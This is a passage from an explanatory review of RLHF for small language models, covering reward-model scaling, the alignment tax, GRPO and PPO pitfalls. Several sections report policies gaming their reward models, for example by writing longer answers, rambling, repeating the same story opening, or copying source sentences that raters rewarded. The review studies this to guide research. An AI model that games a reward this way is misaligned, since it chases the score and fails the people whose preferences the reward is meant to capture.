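| 8 | 64 | −0.32 | 1.35 |

The gold score peaks at 1.36 with the smaller proxy, when the distance d is 2.7, and at 1.79 with the larger one, when d is 4.5. Stopping at a distance of 1 gives the same benefit with either proxy, but continuing to 8 with the smaller one produces a policy worse than the starting policy.

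Gao and colleagues also tested best-of-n sampling, in which an unchanged policy writes n answers and the user gets the one with the highest proxy score. The gold score then follows d × (α − βd). They fitted this formula to results for n up to 1,000, and it predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A proxy with 12 million parameters scored "A sponge" highest out of 10 answers, but scored a rambling description of a tornado highest out of 100. The proxy gave the tornado 0.90 and the sponge 0.23, while the gold model gave the tornado −0.34 and the sponge 0.48. When the policy wrote 30,000 answers, the proxy scored one about a pothole highest, and the gold model scored that answer slightly above the sponge, though few people would agree. The gold model has flaws of its own, and these experiments can't detect a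 policy that exploits them.

### How many comparisons a reward model needs

In the same experiments, reward models of every size were close to guessing until they had about 2,000 comparisons. Their average loss at that point was 0.686, compared with 0.693 for guessing. Training four times on the same 2,000 pairs lowered the loss only to 0.684, but training once on 8,000 different pairs lowered it to 0.655. After the first 2,000 or so comparisons, larger reward models generally improved faster with each extra label.

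Larger reward models did not need many fewer comparisons to cross the threshold, although Gao and colleagues mention that other results inside OpenAI disagreed. At the everyday rate of $4.17 per label, 2,000 comparisons cost about $8,300 and 8,000 cost about $33,000. A real project would probably need more comparisons, because human labels contain mistakes, unlike the gold model's. Starting from an existing reward model, or using preliminary training like Askell's, should reduce the number.

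The formula also shows why developers buy new comparisons as training goes on. Suppose the developer with the smaller proxy stops at a distance of 2, has people label the new policy's answers, trains a new reward model and continues for another 2. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, each stage raises the gold score by 1.31, for a total of 2.61. Using the first reward model for the whole distance of 4 would raise it by 1.23. Gao and colleagues derived this result from their formula but did not test it.

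"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" tested a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving away from the initial model. The penalty did not improve the gold score at any given distance from that model. It only made the policy stop moving away sooner, which a developer could also achieve by ending training early. The paper notes that this finding may depend on its training settings.

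### Longer answers as a way to a higher score

More recent work shows the same weakness when only some of the labels are human. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) trained reward models of 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters on 82,000 pairs of answers. About 46,000 had human labels. The rest were synthetic, with the worse answer written by a stronger language model in response to a slightly off-topic version of the prompt.

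The 7-billion-parameter reward model scored 92.0% on RewardBench, and the 72-billion-parameter one scored 95.2%. The team then used each of the four reward models to train the same 7-billion-parameter policy. With the smallest reward model, the policy raised its reward by writing longer answers, and its result on Arena-Hard, a test with an AI judge, looked much worse after correction for length and style. With the 72-billion-parameter reward model, answer length stayed far more stable, and the corrected result was the best of the four. That policy also scored about 3 points higher on a mathematics competition than the one trained with the smallest reward model. On code, the choice of reward model changed the score by less than 1 point.

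The smaller reward models also gave noisier scores, and Wang and colleagues needed a KL penalty and rescaled rewards to keep training stable with them, but not with the largest model. This fits the finding that a KL penalty works like early stopping, since policy training should end sooner when the reward model fails early.

A reward model with 7 billion parameters is not small by the standard used here. One with 1 billion would probably be even easier to exploit, given how poorly the smallest Skywork models do when the worse answer has the more appealing style.

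A reward model that is more accurate on fixed pairs can train a worse policy. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained policies to write stories, using language models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to judge which story was better. The standard was a 32-billion-parameter judge trained on Reddit votes. One 4-billion-parameter judge agreed with this standard on 79.2% of test pairs partway through its training and on 82.3% at the end, yet the earlier version trained the better policy. Judges that reasoned in writing before choosing were more accurate at every size, but judges that answered directly trained the better policy in seven of eight settings.

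No person rated the stories, so "better" here means better according to the 32-billion-parameter judge. In one setting, 94% of the stories from a policy at its peak began with the same line, which readers would surely notice.

### Larger policies gain less

In two studies, larger policies gained less from a reward model than smaller ones, the opposite of what we would expect if only large models could benefit. Gao and colleagues trained policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less. Both policies reached their peak gold score at almost the same distance from their starting points. The gap between the reward model's score and the gold score was also about the same for both, so the larger policy was no better at exploiting the reward model's errors.

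Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, found the same pattern in much larger models. They trained policies of 9 to 200 billion parameters with a 32-billion-parameter reward model. The average gain on mathematics, code and science tests fell from 4.4% for the smallest policy to 1.9% for the largest. Their reward models learned from preference pairs for chat and right-or-wrong labels for mathematics and code.

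The most likely reason is that a larger policy has less room to improve. After SFT, it already answers more questions correctly, and a reward model of fixed size may not be able to distinguish its good answers from its very good ones. Hou and colleagues also suspect errors in the reward model.

Hou and colleagues also varied the reward model while keeping the policy at 9 billion parameters. The policy averaged 50.7 on five tests before reinforcement learning. PPO with four answers per prompt raised this to 52.3 with a 9-billion-parameter reward model and 53.5 with a 32-billion-parameter one. With 16 answers per prompt, the averages were 53.0 and 53.6, so generating more answers made up for much of the smaller reward model's disadvantage. But on a test of general chat, training with the smaller reward model gave clearly better results. Hou and colleagues suggest that the larger one fitted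 noise in people's preferences.

These results suggest that RLHF doesn't need a large policy, but they don't show that the gain keeps rising as policies shrink. Hou and colleagues tested nothing below 9 billion parameters, and Gao's 1.2-billion-parameter policy learned from a model's labels rather than people's. Small policies may also suffer the severe "alignment taxes" that Bai and colleagues reported, meaning that they do worse on other evaluations after RLHF.

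Raychev and colleagues' results on stories also hint that smaller policies take longer to over-optimise. With a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned before choosing, the 8-billion-parameter policy reached its best score around step 130 and then got worse. Policies of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters reached lower peaks, near the end of the 460 recorded steps.

### A large reward model for a small policy

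A small policy can learn from a larger reward model, as the smallest InstructGPT model did. The reward model is used only during training, so users never have to run it.

Raychev and colleagues tested judges both smaller and larger than the policy. Replacing a 4-billion-parameter judge with a 14-billion-parameter one raised a 4-billion-parameter policy's rating from 1467 to 1630 on a scale like the one used for chess players, a gap that corresponds to winning about 72% of comparisons. That made it almost as good as an 8-billion-parameter policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter judge, which reached 1645. For a developer whose model has to run on a phone, a larger judge is a much better option than a larger policy.

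Other tasks show a similar benefit when models are trained with AI judges and no human labels. In *Are Tools Always Beneficial?* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images scored 69.1 on one test before training, 80.1 after training with a 7-billion-parameter judge, and 90.1 after training with a 72-billion-parameter judge. The smaller judge therefore produced just over half the gain of the larger one. In *DRT* (2026), the benefit of size levelled off early, and judges of 14 billion parameters and above all came within a point of a judge with 235 billion. Those judges could compare each step of the policy's reasoning with a reference solution, which is easier than judging most human preferences.

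The extra computing costs little compared with human labels. Scoring takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so a 72-billion-parameter reward model needs about 7 × 10¹⁹ operations to score a million 500-token answers. That takes 50 chip-hours on the rented chips from the earlier example and costs $125. The actual cost would be higher because the model also processes the prompts and doesn't fit on one ordinary chip, but even ten times as much would be less than 1% of the $208,000 that 50,000 everyday comparisons cost.

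Small reward models make more sense when they must run every time someone uses the policy, for example to choose the best of several answers on a phone. They can also do well in a narrow field. In *CodeScaler* (2026), policies trained with code reward models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters averaged 35.4, 37.2 and 38.6 on programming tests, so size helped. But a policy trained with an 8-billion-parameter reward model from Skywork averaged 29.3, lower than with any of the three.

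A developer who uses an existing large reward model also adopts the preferences it was trained on, which may differ from those of the developer's users. Wang and colleagues also found that prompts unlike those in the reward model's training data often made policy training unstable, and sometimes made it collapse. A few thousand human comparisons of the small policy's answers would show whether the reward model scores those answers reliably.

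Even a perfect reward model can only reinforce answers that the policy sometimes generates. If a small policy gets a problem wrong in all 16 attempts, the reward model can score the least bad one highest, but it can't supply a correct answer.

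## Experiments with real human labels across model sizes

A developer has to train a small policy to find out whether it writes enough good answers to learn from. To tell whether RLHF helped, the developer needs to compare the trained model with one of the same size that has had only SFT. Beating a base model is much weaker evidence, because SFT alone can do that.

Few researchers have made this comparison on small models with human labels. OpenAI and Anthropic ran the main experiments between 2019 and 2022, and much of the later work on small models reuses their labels or gets new ones from another model.

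### A 774-million-parameter model that learned to copy

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) trained the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 on two kinds of task. The easier one was to continue a passage from a book in either a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style. Workers from the labelling company Scale AI read four continuations at a time and picked the best. After training on 5,000 of these choices for each style, people preferred the trained model's text to the starting model's 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for description. Using 20,000 choices instead of 5,000 made almost no difference.

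People also preferred the cheerful model 77% of the time to one trained on an automatic signal from a classifier trained to recognise positive Amazon reviews. This small model therefore learned something from human labels that the cheaper signal did not provide.

The harder task, summarising Reddit posts and news articles, took 60,000 labels. People preferred the RLHF model's summaries to those of an SFT model of the same size 97% of the time for Reddit and 80% for news. They also preferred the RLHF model's summaries to ones written by people, 96% of the time for Reddit and 84% for news.

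These figures probably make the model look better than it was. It had learned to copy whole sentences from the source, which it did 71% of the time for Reddit and 98% for news, and people slightly preferred the first three sentences of the text to its summaries. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some workers looked for copied sentences as a quick way to confirm that a summary was accurate. On Reddit posts, the workers and the researchers chose the same summary out of four only 46% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

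Copying made the summaries more accurate. The researchers checked 30 Reddit summaries from each model and found that 26 of the RLHF model's were accurate, compared with eight of the SFT model's. The SFT model often paraphrased badly and swapped people's names.

The model that copied had gone straight to reinforcement learning without SFT. The team also trained a version with SFT first and then RLHF, as developers normally do now, and it copied far less. The team did not compare this version directly with the SFT model, but compared each with the first three sentences of the text. Adding RLHF raised the win rate against those sentences from 3% to 25% on Reddit posts, but only from 11% to 15% on news. Accuracy rose only slightly, from 8 to 11 summaries out of 30 on Reddit and from 19 to 20 on news.

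### Better summaries at 1.3 billion parameters

OpenAI put much more effort into the labels in its next attempt, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). The researchers paid labellers by the hour, trained them, answered their questions in a shared chat room and dismissed those who performed worst. The labellers wrote down what each summary seemed to mean before they read the post, which exposed ambiguities they might otherwise have missed. On a subset of the data, they agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with one another.

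"Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" collected 64,832 comparisons of Reddit summaries and used PPO to train models of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, each with a reward model of the same size. People preferred the smaller model's summaries to those written by Reddit users 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an SFT model ten times as large. If a small SFT model does no better than a large one, RLHF added at least 18 percentage points at 1.3 billion parameters.

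A second test compares models of the same size directly. The team had its models summarise news articles, which neither the SFT nor the RLHF training had covered, and people rated the results out of 7:

| Parameters | SFT rating | RLHF rating | SFT length (characters) | RLHF length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 4.26 | 4.86 | 138 | 166 |
| 6.7 billion | 4.41 | 5.25 | 127 | 175 |

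The smaller model gained 0.60 points and the larger one 0.84. The small RLHF model also beat the larger SFT model.

Some of the gain came from longer summaries. Stiennon and colleagues estimated how much each model's rating rose per 100 extra characters. By their estimates for the two 1.3-billion-parameter models, the 28 extra characters account for 0.19 to 0.36 points of the 0.60-point gain. For the larger models, length accounts for 0.18 to 0.42 points of the 0.84-point gain. RLHF therefore seems to have improved the summaries at both sizes, and to have helped the larger model more.

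The RLHF models benefited from thousands of hours of paid labelling, while the SFT models learned from summaries that Reddit users had written for free. A fair test would spend the same number of hours writing excellent summaries for the SFT models to imitate, which Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge but say they could not afford. Their results show that comparisons add something to free demonstrations, but not whether a developer should pay for comparisons rather than good demonstrations. At the 67 cents that Lee and colleagues estimated for comparing two Reddit summaries, the comparisons would cost about $43,000, and the extra writing step probably made them more expensive.

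Too much training against the reward model could also erase the gain. The team trained several policies against an earlier reward model, some further than others, and asked people to judge the summaries. Light training improved the summaries, but with heavy training people liked them less and less while the reward model predicted that they would like them more. Gao and colleagues later measured the same over-optimisation with a model in place of the human judges.

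### The same comparisons with open models

OpenAI released its comparisons, so other researchers could repeat the experiment without paying for labels. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) repeated it in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, using Pythia, a family of open models, at 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. The public training set has about 93,000 comparisons, more than the number given in the original paper. The team trained each size four times from different random starts.

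Larger models improved more in quality, as in OpenAI's experiment, and the 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter models beat OpenAI's 1.3-billion-parameter model. People supplied the training labels, but GPT-3.5 judged the summaries, so these results are weaker evidence of what people prefer than those of the original study.

The paper also lists more than 20 details that a developer has to get right. For example, programmers often use the same marker for the end of a text and for the blank space that pads short texts to a standard length. Training ignores the padding, so it ignores the end marker too, and the model never learns to stop writing. Someone who made a mistake like this with a small model could easily conclude that small models don't benefit from human feedback.

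The choice of training algorithm matters too. *Reinforcement Learning via Value Gradient Flow* (2026) compares several algorithms on a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, using the human comparisons from OpenAI's summary project and from Bai and colleagues' dialogue project. GPT-4 judged how often the model's output beat a human-written summary, or the dialogue reply that a person had originally chosen:

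| Training | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 48.5% | 46.2% |
| PPO | 57.3% | 45.5% |
| DPO | 61.2% | 51.5% |
| Best of several SFT answers, chosen by the reward model | 58.3% | 49.0% |
| The paper's new method | 68.1% | 59.0% |

For summaries, every method improved on SFT by at least 8.8 points. For dialogue, PPO gained nothing and DPO gained 5 points. The new method scored best, but new methods usually do in the papers that introduce them, and its inventors may have spent less effort tuning the older ones. Excluding it, results with the same labels and small model ranged from a slight loss to a gain of 13 points. The labels may therefore still be useful when PPO fails on a small model.

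Other recent work on this task also focuses on algorithms. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) proposes new training objectives that achieved higher win rates, as judged by GPT-4, than the existing methods at both 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (2025) includes a model as small as 410 million parameters. In its method, some machines write answers while others train the policy, so the policy learns from answers written by slightly older versions of itself. This reduces waiting time, and the resulting model had a better combination of win rate and closeness to its starting point than models trained only on their own latest answers.

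Pythia dates from 2023, and newer small models usually start out much more capable. They may gain less from the same labels, as larger policies did in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

### Following instructions at three sizes

Summarising Reddit posts is a narrow task, and a small model might learn it without becoming more helpful in general. InstructGPT covered a much broader range of tasks. Ouyang and colleagues trained its reward model on rankings of answers to about 33,000 prompts, most of them from customers who wanted something written, explained or rewritten.

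In the InstructGPT experiments, people ranked models trained with RLHF above those with only SFT, and plain GPT-3 last, at all three model sizes. This ranking is more useful than the well-known preference for the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT over the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF because GPT-3 had not had SFT either. The paper's text gives an exact win rate against SFT only at 175 billion parameters, where people preferred InstructGPT 73% of the time.

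Contractors who had labelled none of the training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as those who had supplied the labels.

Ouyang and colleagues also gave every version the same standard tests. The table shows the share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA, a reading comprehension score from a test called SQuAD, and a score for translation from French to English. The last two tests included worked examples in the prompt. The final column is for the full InstructGPT recipe, which mixes ordinary text from GPT-3's original training into the reinforcement learning:

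| Test | Parameters | GPT-3 | SFT | RLHF | RLHF with ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful answers (%) | 1.3 billion | 31.2 | 32.4 | 54.6 | 29.7 |
| | 6 billion | 22.0 | 43.6 | 58.6 | 47.6 |
| | 175 billion | 28.4 | 51.5 | 75.5 | 71.2 |
| Reading comprehension | 1.3 billion | 58.9 | 46.6 | 48.1 | 58.3 |
| | 6 billion | 62.3 | 53.9 | 52.3 | 63.8 |
| | 175 billion | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
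| French to English | 1.3 billion | 31.4 | 24.7 | 21.7 | 27.7 |
| | 6 billion | 35.5 | 31.8 | 30.0 | 33.6 |
| | 175 billion | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

RLHF without the ordinary text made the smallest model 22 points more truthful than SFT did, almost as large a gain as the 24 points at 175 billion parameters. The share of answers that were both truthful and informative also rose, from 27% after SFT to 52% after RLHF, so the gain didn't come from evasive answers.

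The reading scores are more surprising. After SFT, the smallest model scored 12 points below GPT-3, and the version with RLHF did slightly better than the SFT one. At 175 billion parameters, SFT lowered the score by only 4 points, but the RLHF version scored another 14 points lower. For the small model, most of the alignment tax on this test seems to come from imitating demonstrations. The comparison doesn't fully separate the effects of SFT and RLHF, because the RLHF models started from a lighter version of SFT, with two passes through the demonstrations instead of 16.

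### Lower test scores in small models

Bai and colleagues covered a far wider range of sizes, training seven models from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each about four times as large as the one before. Their main dataset had about 140,000 human comparisons. People chose the more helpful reply in roughly two thirds of these. In the rest, they tried to provoke harmful replies and marked the more harmful one.

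Each policy in this project started from a model trained to imitate a 52-billion-parameter model whose prompt contained examples of helpful conversations. The project used these starting models in place of the SFT models used elsewhere, and did no SFT on human demonstrations.

Crowdworkers preferred the RLHF models to the starting models by a margin that stayed roughly the same as model size increased. Even models of about a billion parameters or less, more than fifty times smaller than the largest, improved. Bai and colleagues found this interesting because almost all the labelled answers came from 52-billion-parameter models. The reward models had been trained on few answers like those a small policy produces, and the smaller policies were also harder to train stably.

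The standard tests gave the opposite result for small models. The team averaged accuracy over seven tests of knowledge, reasoning and text completion. When the prompt contained no worked examples, RLHF lowered the average for small models and raised it at 13 and 52 billion parameters. The next size below 13 billion was about 3 billion, so RLHF probably starts to help somewhere between those two sizes. If so, it lowers average accuracy across the whole range from 100 million to 3 billion parameters.

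When the prompt contained no worked examples, RLHF improved the two largest models on six of the seven tests, all except TriviaQA, which asks for facts. When the prompt did contain worked examples, RLHF made no difference to their average. Tests of Python programming also showed losses in small models and gains in large ones, though the team had to leave out its 3-billion-parameter coding model because the training was unstable.

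### How people can prefer a model that scores lower

Human ratings and standard tests measure different things. About 57% of InstructGPT's prompts asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and only about 18% asked for the classification and question answering that standard tests mostly cover. A small model can also learn to follow the request, use a sensible format and stop at the right point without learning any new facts. People notice these improvements even though multiple-choice tests measure almost none of them.

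A model can score lower after RLHF without losing knowledge, because RLHF narrows the range of text it is likely to write. If a test asks for the last word of a passage, a model trained to reply in full sentences may give that word a lower probability than before, even if it could still work out the answer. Bai and colleagues note that rigid formats cause problems of this kind. They also found that listing the options in multiple-choice questions helped large models and hurt small ones, so the improvement with size may be less sudden than it looks.

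Some of the loss is probably real, though. Larger models tend to forget less when they learn something new, which Bai and colleagues suggest is part of why RLHF didn't damage theirs. Their training also did little to protect old abilities, since it included no ordinary text and the KL penalty was so weak that they thought it might be unnecessary.

The evidence that the tax is higher for small models is mixed. In the InstructGPT results without ordinary text in the training mix, the largest model lost the most compared with GPT-3 on both reading comprehension and translation. It also lost almost 4 points on HellaSwag, a test of common sense on which Bai's 52-billion-parameter model gained. One possible reason is that OpenAI's largest policy learned from a reward model with only 6 billion parameters, but nobody has tested this by repeating the experiment with a larger reward model. The claim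 that the tax falls with size therefore rests mainly on one 2022 project that used a single training recipe.

### Reducing the alignment tax

Mixing in ordinary text is the remedy with the best evidence from human labels. For every answer in the reinforcement learning, Ouyang and colleagues also trained the model on eight examples from GPT-3's original training data. The quantity they maximised was

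E[ r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x)) ] + γ · E[ log π(z) ]

The first part is the reward with its KL penalty, as before. The second part raises the probability of ordinary text z, and γ sets its weight. In trials with the 1.3-billion-parameter model, γ values of 20 or more restored reading comprehension with little loss of reward. The team chose 27.8 for all three sizes.

The small model's reading scores didn't recover when the team used GPT-3 as the reference model and raised the KL penalty, β, to 100 times its usual value, and its reward dropped sharply. This is probably because the penalty only keeps the model close to GPT-3 on the training prompts, while ordinary text also trains it on other material. Training for less time may also help. When the team trained the 1.3-billion-parameter model for twice as long, it began above GPT-3 on two reading tests and finished slightly below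 it.

People liked the InstructGPT models about as much with the ordinary text as without it. For the smallest model, however, adding the text cut the share of truthful answers from 54.6% to 29.7%, which erased the whole gain in truthfulness from RLHF. At 175 billion parameters, the share fell by only about 4 points. The ordinary text comes largely from the internet and contains many of the popular misconceptions that TruthfulQA tests for, so a small model may go back to repeating them. A developer who adds ordinary text when training a small model should test its truthfulness again, since a recovery in reading comprehension could hide the loss.

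Averaging the model's weights is simpler. The developer keeps a copy of the model from before RLHF and sets each parameter to a value between the old one and the new one:

θ = (1 − a) · θ_before + a · θ_after

If a is 0.5, every parameter ends up halfway between its values before and after RLHF. Lin and colleagues tested this averaging on a 3-billion-parameter model in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023). For a given level of reward, it preserved more of the model's earlier abilities than the other remedies they tried. It needs no further training or human labels, so a small developer can try several values of a and keep the best compromise. The reward is only a reward model's score, so the developer would still need some human comparisons to check that people like the averaged model as much.

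### Using written feedback

Written feedback only helps a model that can understand it. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) describes a method that needed only 100 human comments on summaries. GPT-3 wrote a summary, a person wrote what was wrong with it, and GPT-3 produced several revisions. The method then fine-tuned GPT-3 on the revision that best matched each comment.

People preferred the resulting summaries to human-written ones 51% of the time, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned on the original, unrevised summaries and 35% for InstructGPT. In direct comparisons between the two fine-tuned models, people preferred the one trained on revisions 57% of the time. Each figure has a margin of error of about 5 points, so the comments probably help, but not by a large amount.

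The method worked because the model had 175 billion parameters. In a separate test on artificial examples, only models of that size could reliably revise a text according to feedback. In 2022, a developer with a small model would have needed a much larger model to write the revisions for this method.

Much smaller models can now use comments. In Don-Yehiya and colleagues' 2026 experiment, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 fixed about twice as many problems when it could read the user's comment. Kleine Buening and colleagues used complaints to improve a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 on general chat. AI models judged both results, and both models have more than 3 billion parameters. For smaller models, it is safer to use Shi and colleagues' method, in which a larger model reads the complaint and writes the better answer.

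## Reinforcement learning in models below 500 million parameters

A model too small to revise its writing in response to a comment can still learn from a score, but only if it sometimes writes good answers that training can reinforce.

### Good answers have to turn up by chance

Suppose the policy answers a prompt well with probability p, and the trainer samples eight answers. The chance that at least one of them is good is

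1 − (1 − p)^8

If p is 0.001, this chance is 0.8%, so a good answer turns up for about one prompt in 125. If p is 0.2, the chance is 83%.

Two models of almost the same size can have very different values of p. *MobileLLM-R1* (2025) compares base models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. SmolLM2, with 135 million parameters, solves 1.8% of them, while a MobileLLM-R1 model with 140 million solves 16.3%. If every problem were equally hard, eight attempts would produce at least one correct answer 13.5% of the time for the first model and 76% for the second. The real figures are probably lower, because a model tends to solve the same easy problems repeatedly.

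Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a newer algorithm than PPO, makes the need for good answers explicit. PPO trains an extra network to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and compares each answer with others to the same prompt:

advantage = (answer's reward − group's mean reward) / group's standard deviation

If one answer in a group of eight is correct and earns 1 while the rest earn 0, the correct answer has an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong one has −0.38. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the group provides no learning signal, as *VeriGate* (2026) points out. Lambert notes that developers often sample far more answers per prompt with GRPO than with PPO because the advantage depends entirely on comparison within the group.

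In *Once Upon a Time*, Martins, Bashir and colleagues (2025) applied reinforcement learning to checkpoints from different stages of one model's pretraining. They used PPO to train the model, which had the smallest GPT-2 architecture, to write stories, with scores from 0 to 9 given by Llama 3.1 8B as the reward. The checkpoint at 20 million words scored close to zero both before and after PPO. The checkpoints at 90 million and 200 million words gained the most, and the one at 900 million gained less but finished with the highest scores.

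The 20-million-word version did learn to write longer stories. The reward included a bonus for length, and filling the 100-token limit was worth as much as 3.6 of the nine points for quality. The model could already vary the length of its stories, so PPO increased it.

After PPO, the 90-million-word version averaged 2.3 points out of 9, more than the 500-million-word version had scored before PPO. This saved a lot of text but not computing, since each PPO run took 20 GPU-hours, more than twice as long as pretraining on the full 900 million words. The score is also still low, and no people rated the stories.

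Reinforcement learning is easier when the model already succeeds often. *Asynchronous RLHF* (Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues, 2024) raised the share of GSM8K problems that a 1-billion-parameter model solved from 40% after SFT to 52%.

### Partial credit for wrong answers

A more generous reward can help when correct answers are rare. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train an 800-million-parameter Qwen3.5 model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. A rule compared each answer with the correct one, so training used no human labels or reward model.

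The team tried three rewards. The first gave 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else. The second gave partial credit for shared words, so "President Barack Obama" would earn 0.8 if the correct answer were "Barack Obama". The third also gave partial credit, and gave 0.1 for a completely wrong answer in the right format.

Before training, the model's answers exactly matched the correct ones 9.2% of the time, averaged over seven tests. After up to 180 training steps, the average over three runs was 27.1% with the exact-match reward, 30.5% with partial credit, and 30.7% with partial credit plus the format reward. The exact-match reward came last in all three sets of runs, even though the team measured exact matches. The best run reached 35.2% after 310 steps.

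The formula above may explain why. Early in training, about 4.6% of the answers matched exactly, and the team sampled five per question. At most about 21% of the groups would then contain a match, and the model would learn nothing from the rest under the exact-match reward. Jayadas and colleagues propose this explanation but did not record how much the rewards varied within each group. One of the exact-match runs reached 31.8% by step 310, so training with this reward may just be slower.

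The team had already raised the untrained model's score about elevenfold by shortening and rewording the prompt. A developer with a small model can try this first, since it costs almost nothing and makes good answers more common.

A reward model trained on human comparisons gives graded scores, so it may suit a small policy better than right-or-wrong checks do. But if all of the policy's answers are poor, the differences between their scores may be mostly noise.

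### Fifteen runs of the classic recipe

In *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents*, Haque, Islam and Karray ran the full sequence of SFT, reward modeling and PPO on five models. Three were Pythia models, with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, and two were SmolLM2 models, with 135 and 360 million. They trained each model separately on simple children's stories, news articles and Wikipedia text, for a total of fifteen runs with the same settings.

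Each run began with SFT on 10,000 examples. A program then made preference pairs by cutting a real passage off halfway, shuffling its sentences or replacing it with the continuation of a different passage. The reward model, built from the fine-tuned model, learned to score the original higher. PPO then trained the policy for 250 steps with 32 answers per step, or 8,000 answers in total. All the experiments together took about 16 GPU-hours, which would cost $40 at the $2.50 an hour assumed earlier.

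### Failures in the software and the arithmetic

Haque and colleagues found three problems that can ruin PPO on models this small. The first involves LoRA, a common training method that saves memory by freezing the original weights and training a small set of added weights, called an adapter. Some versions of the PPO software wrongly freeze an adapter from SFT as well. The program then generates answers, scores them and calculates a loss, but the model never changes. The program doesn't crash, so a developer could easily conclude that reinforcement learning doesn't work on small models. The solution is to merge the adapter into the original weights after SFT and attach a new one. The merged model also serves as the reference for the KL penalty.

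Rounding causes another failure. PPO measures how much a token's probability has changed by subtracting one log-probability from another and exponentiating the difference. To save memory, developers often store numbers in bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. Between 8 and 16, it can store only multiples of 0.0625. Log-probabilities of −10.03 and −10.04 are therefore rounded to −10 and −10.0625, which makes the difference 0.0625 instead of 0.01.

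One such error does little harm, but Haque and colleagues report that in models below 200 million parameters, the ratio of probabilities can exceed a million within the first few updates and crash the run. They avoided this by using float32, which keeps about seven digits, throughout the PPO stage.

The policy can also collapse into incoherent text when the reward model gives a few answers extreme scores and PPO makes large updates towards them. Haque and colleagues rescaled the scores in each batch and capped the extremes. They also skipped any small batch in which the average probability ratio was above 5. The program saved the weights before each update and restored them if the update produced infinite or undefined values, but this check can't detect a policy that has started to write fluent nonsense.

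The team tested these fixes on the 70-million-parameter model with children's stories. Passing the SFT adapter straight to PPO changed nothing. When they made the adapter trainable by hand, without a reference model, training failed in the first small batch. With all the fixes, training ran to the end, but the average reward-model score fell from 6.61 to 6.53.

### Three gains and one loss

Haque and colleagues explain their results partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it had to choose among 20 equally likely ones. Lower is better. The table shows how often the model trained with PPO would beat its own SFT version, with the SFT model's perplexity in brackets:

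| Model | Stories | News | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70 million | 48.6% (51.4) | 45.7% (70.3) | 48.6% (115.1) |
| SmolLM2, 135 million | 53.0% (7.0) | 47.1% (18.8) | 50.3% (24.4) |
| Pythia, 160 million | 52.8% (13.5) | 45.6% (29.4) | 50.5% (53.5) |
| SmolLM2, 360 million | 59.7% (5.3) | 50.0% (12.7) | 56.5% (16.7) |
| Pythia, 410 million | 59.9% (6.5) | 45.9% (16.2) | 39.9% (25.4) |

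Three of the fifteen runs improved the reward-model score by a statistically significant amount. These were the runs of the two largest models on stories and of the 360-million-parameter SmolLM2 on Wikipedia. The 410-million-parameter Pythia got significantly worse on Wikipedia.

The gain on Wikipedia could be luck. Its p-value is about 0.02, and if PPO has no effect, fifteen tests at the usual 5% threshold still have a 54% chance of producing at least one false positive. The other two gains and the loss are too large to dismiss this way. But the team trained each configuration only once, so the tests don't measure how much the results would vary between training runs.

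The win rates are also weak evidence of better writing. Haque and colleagues calculated them from the mean and spread of scores given by the reward model used to train the policy, not from human comparisons of the texts. On Wikipedia, the 360-million-parameter model's score rose while its word overlap with the real continuations fell by about a third. Even if the win rates are accurate, 60% is modest compared with Ziegler and colleagues' result on the cheerfulness task, where people preferred the 774-million-parameter model to its starting point 88% of the time.

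### Does low perplexity predict a gain?

Haque and colleagues conclude that PPO helps when the SFT model's perplexity is below 20 and the reward is informative, and that these conditions matter more than the number of parameters. They expect no improvement from PPO if the perplexity is above 50. Between 20 and 50, they suggest that improving the SFT data may help more than PPO.

Eight of the runs started with a perplexity below 20, including all three that improved significantly. But none of the three news runs in this group improved. The 360-million-parameter SmolLM2 improved on Wikipedia, where it started at 16.7, but not on news, where it started at 12.7. A low starting perplexity may therefore be necessary for a gain, but it is not sufficient.

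An uninformative reward could explain the news results. For example, a news article with its sentences shuffled may still read fairly well, which would make the damaged version harder to recognise. But Haque and colleagues don't separately report how well each reward model distinguished good text from bad, so their results can't test this explanation. The threshold of 20 is also imprecise, since any value between 17 and 24 would fit the results at least as well.

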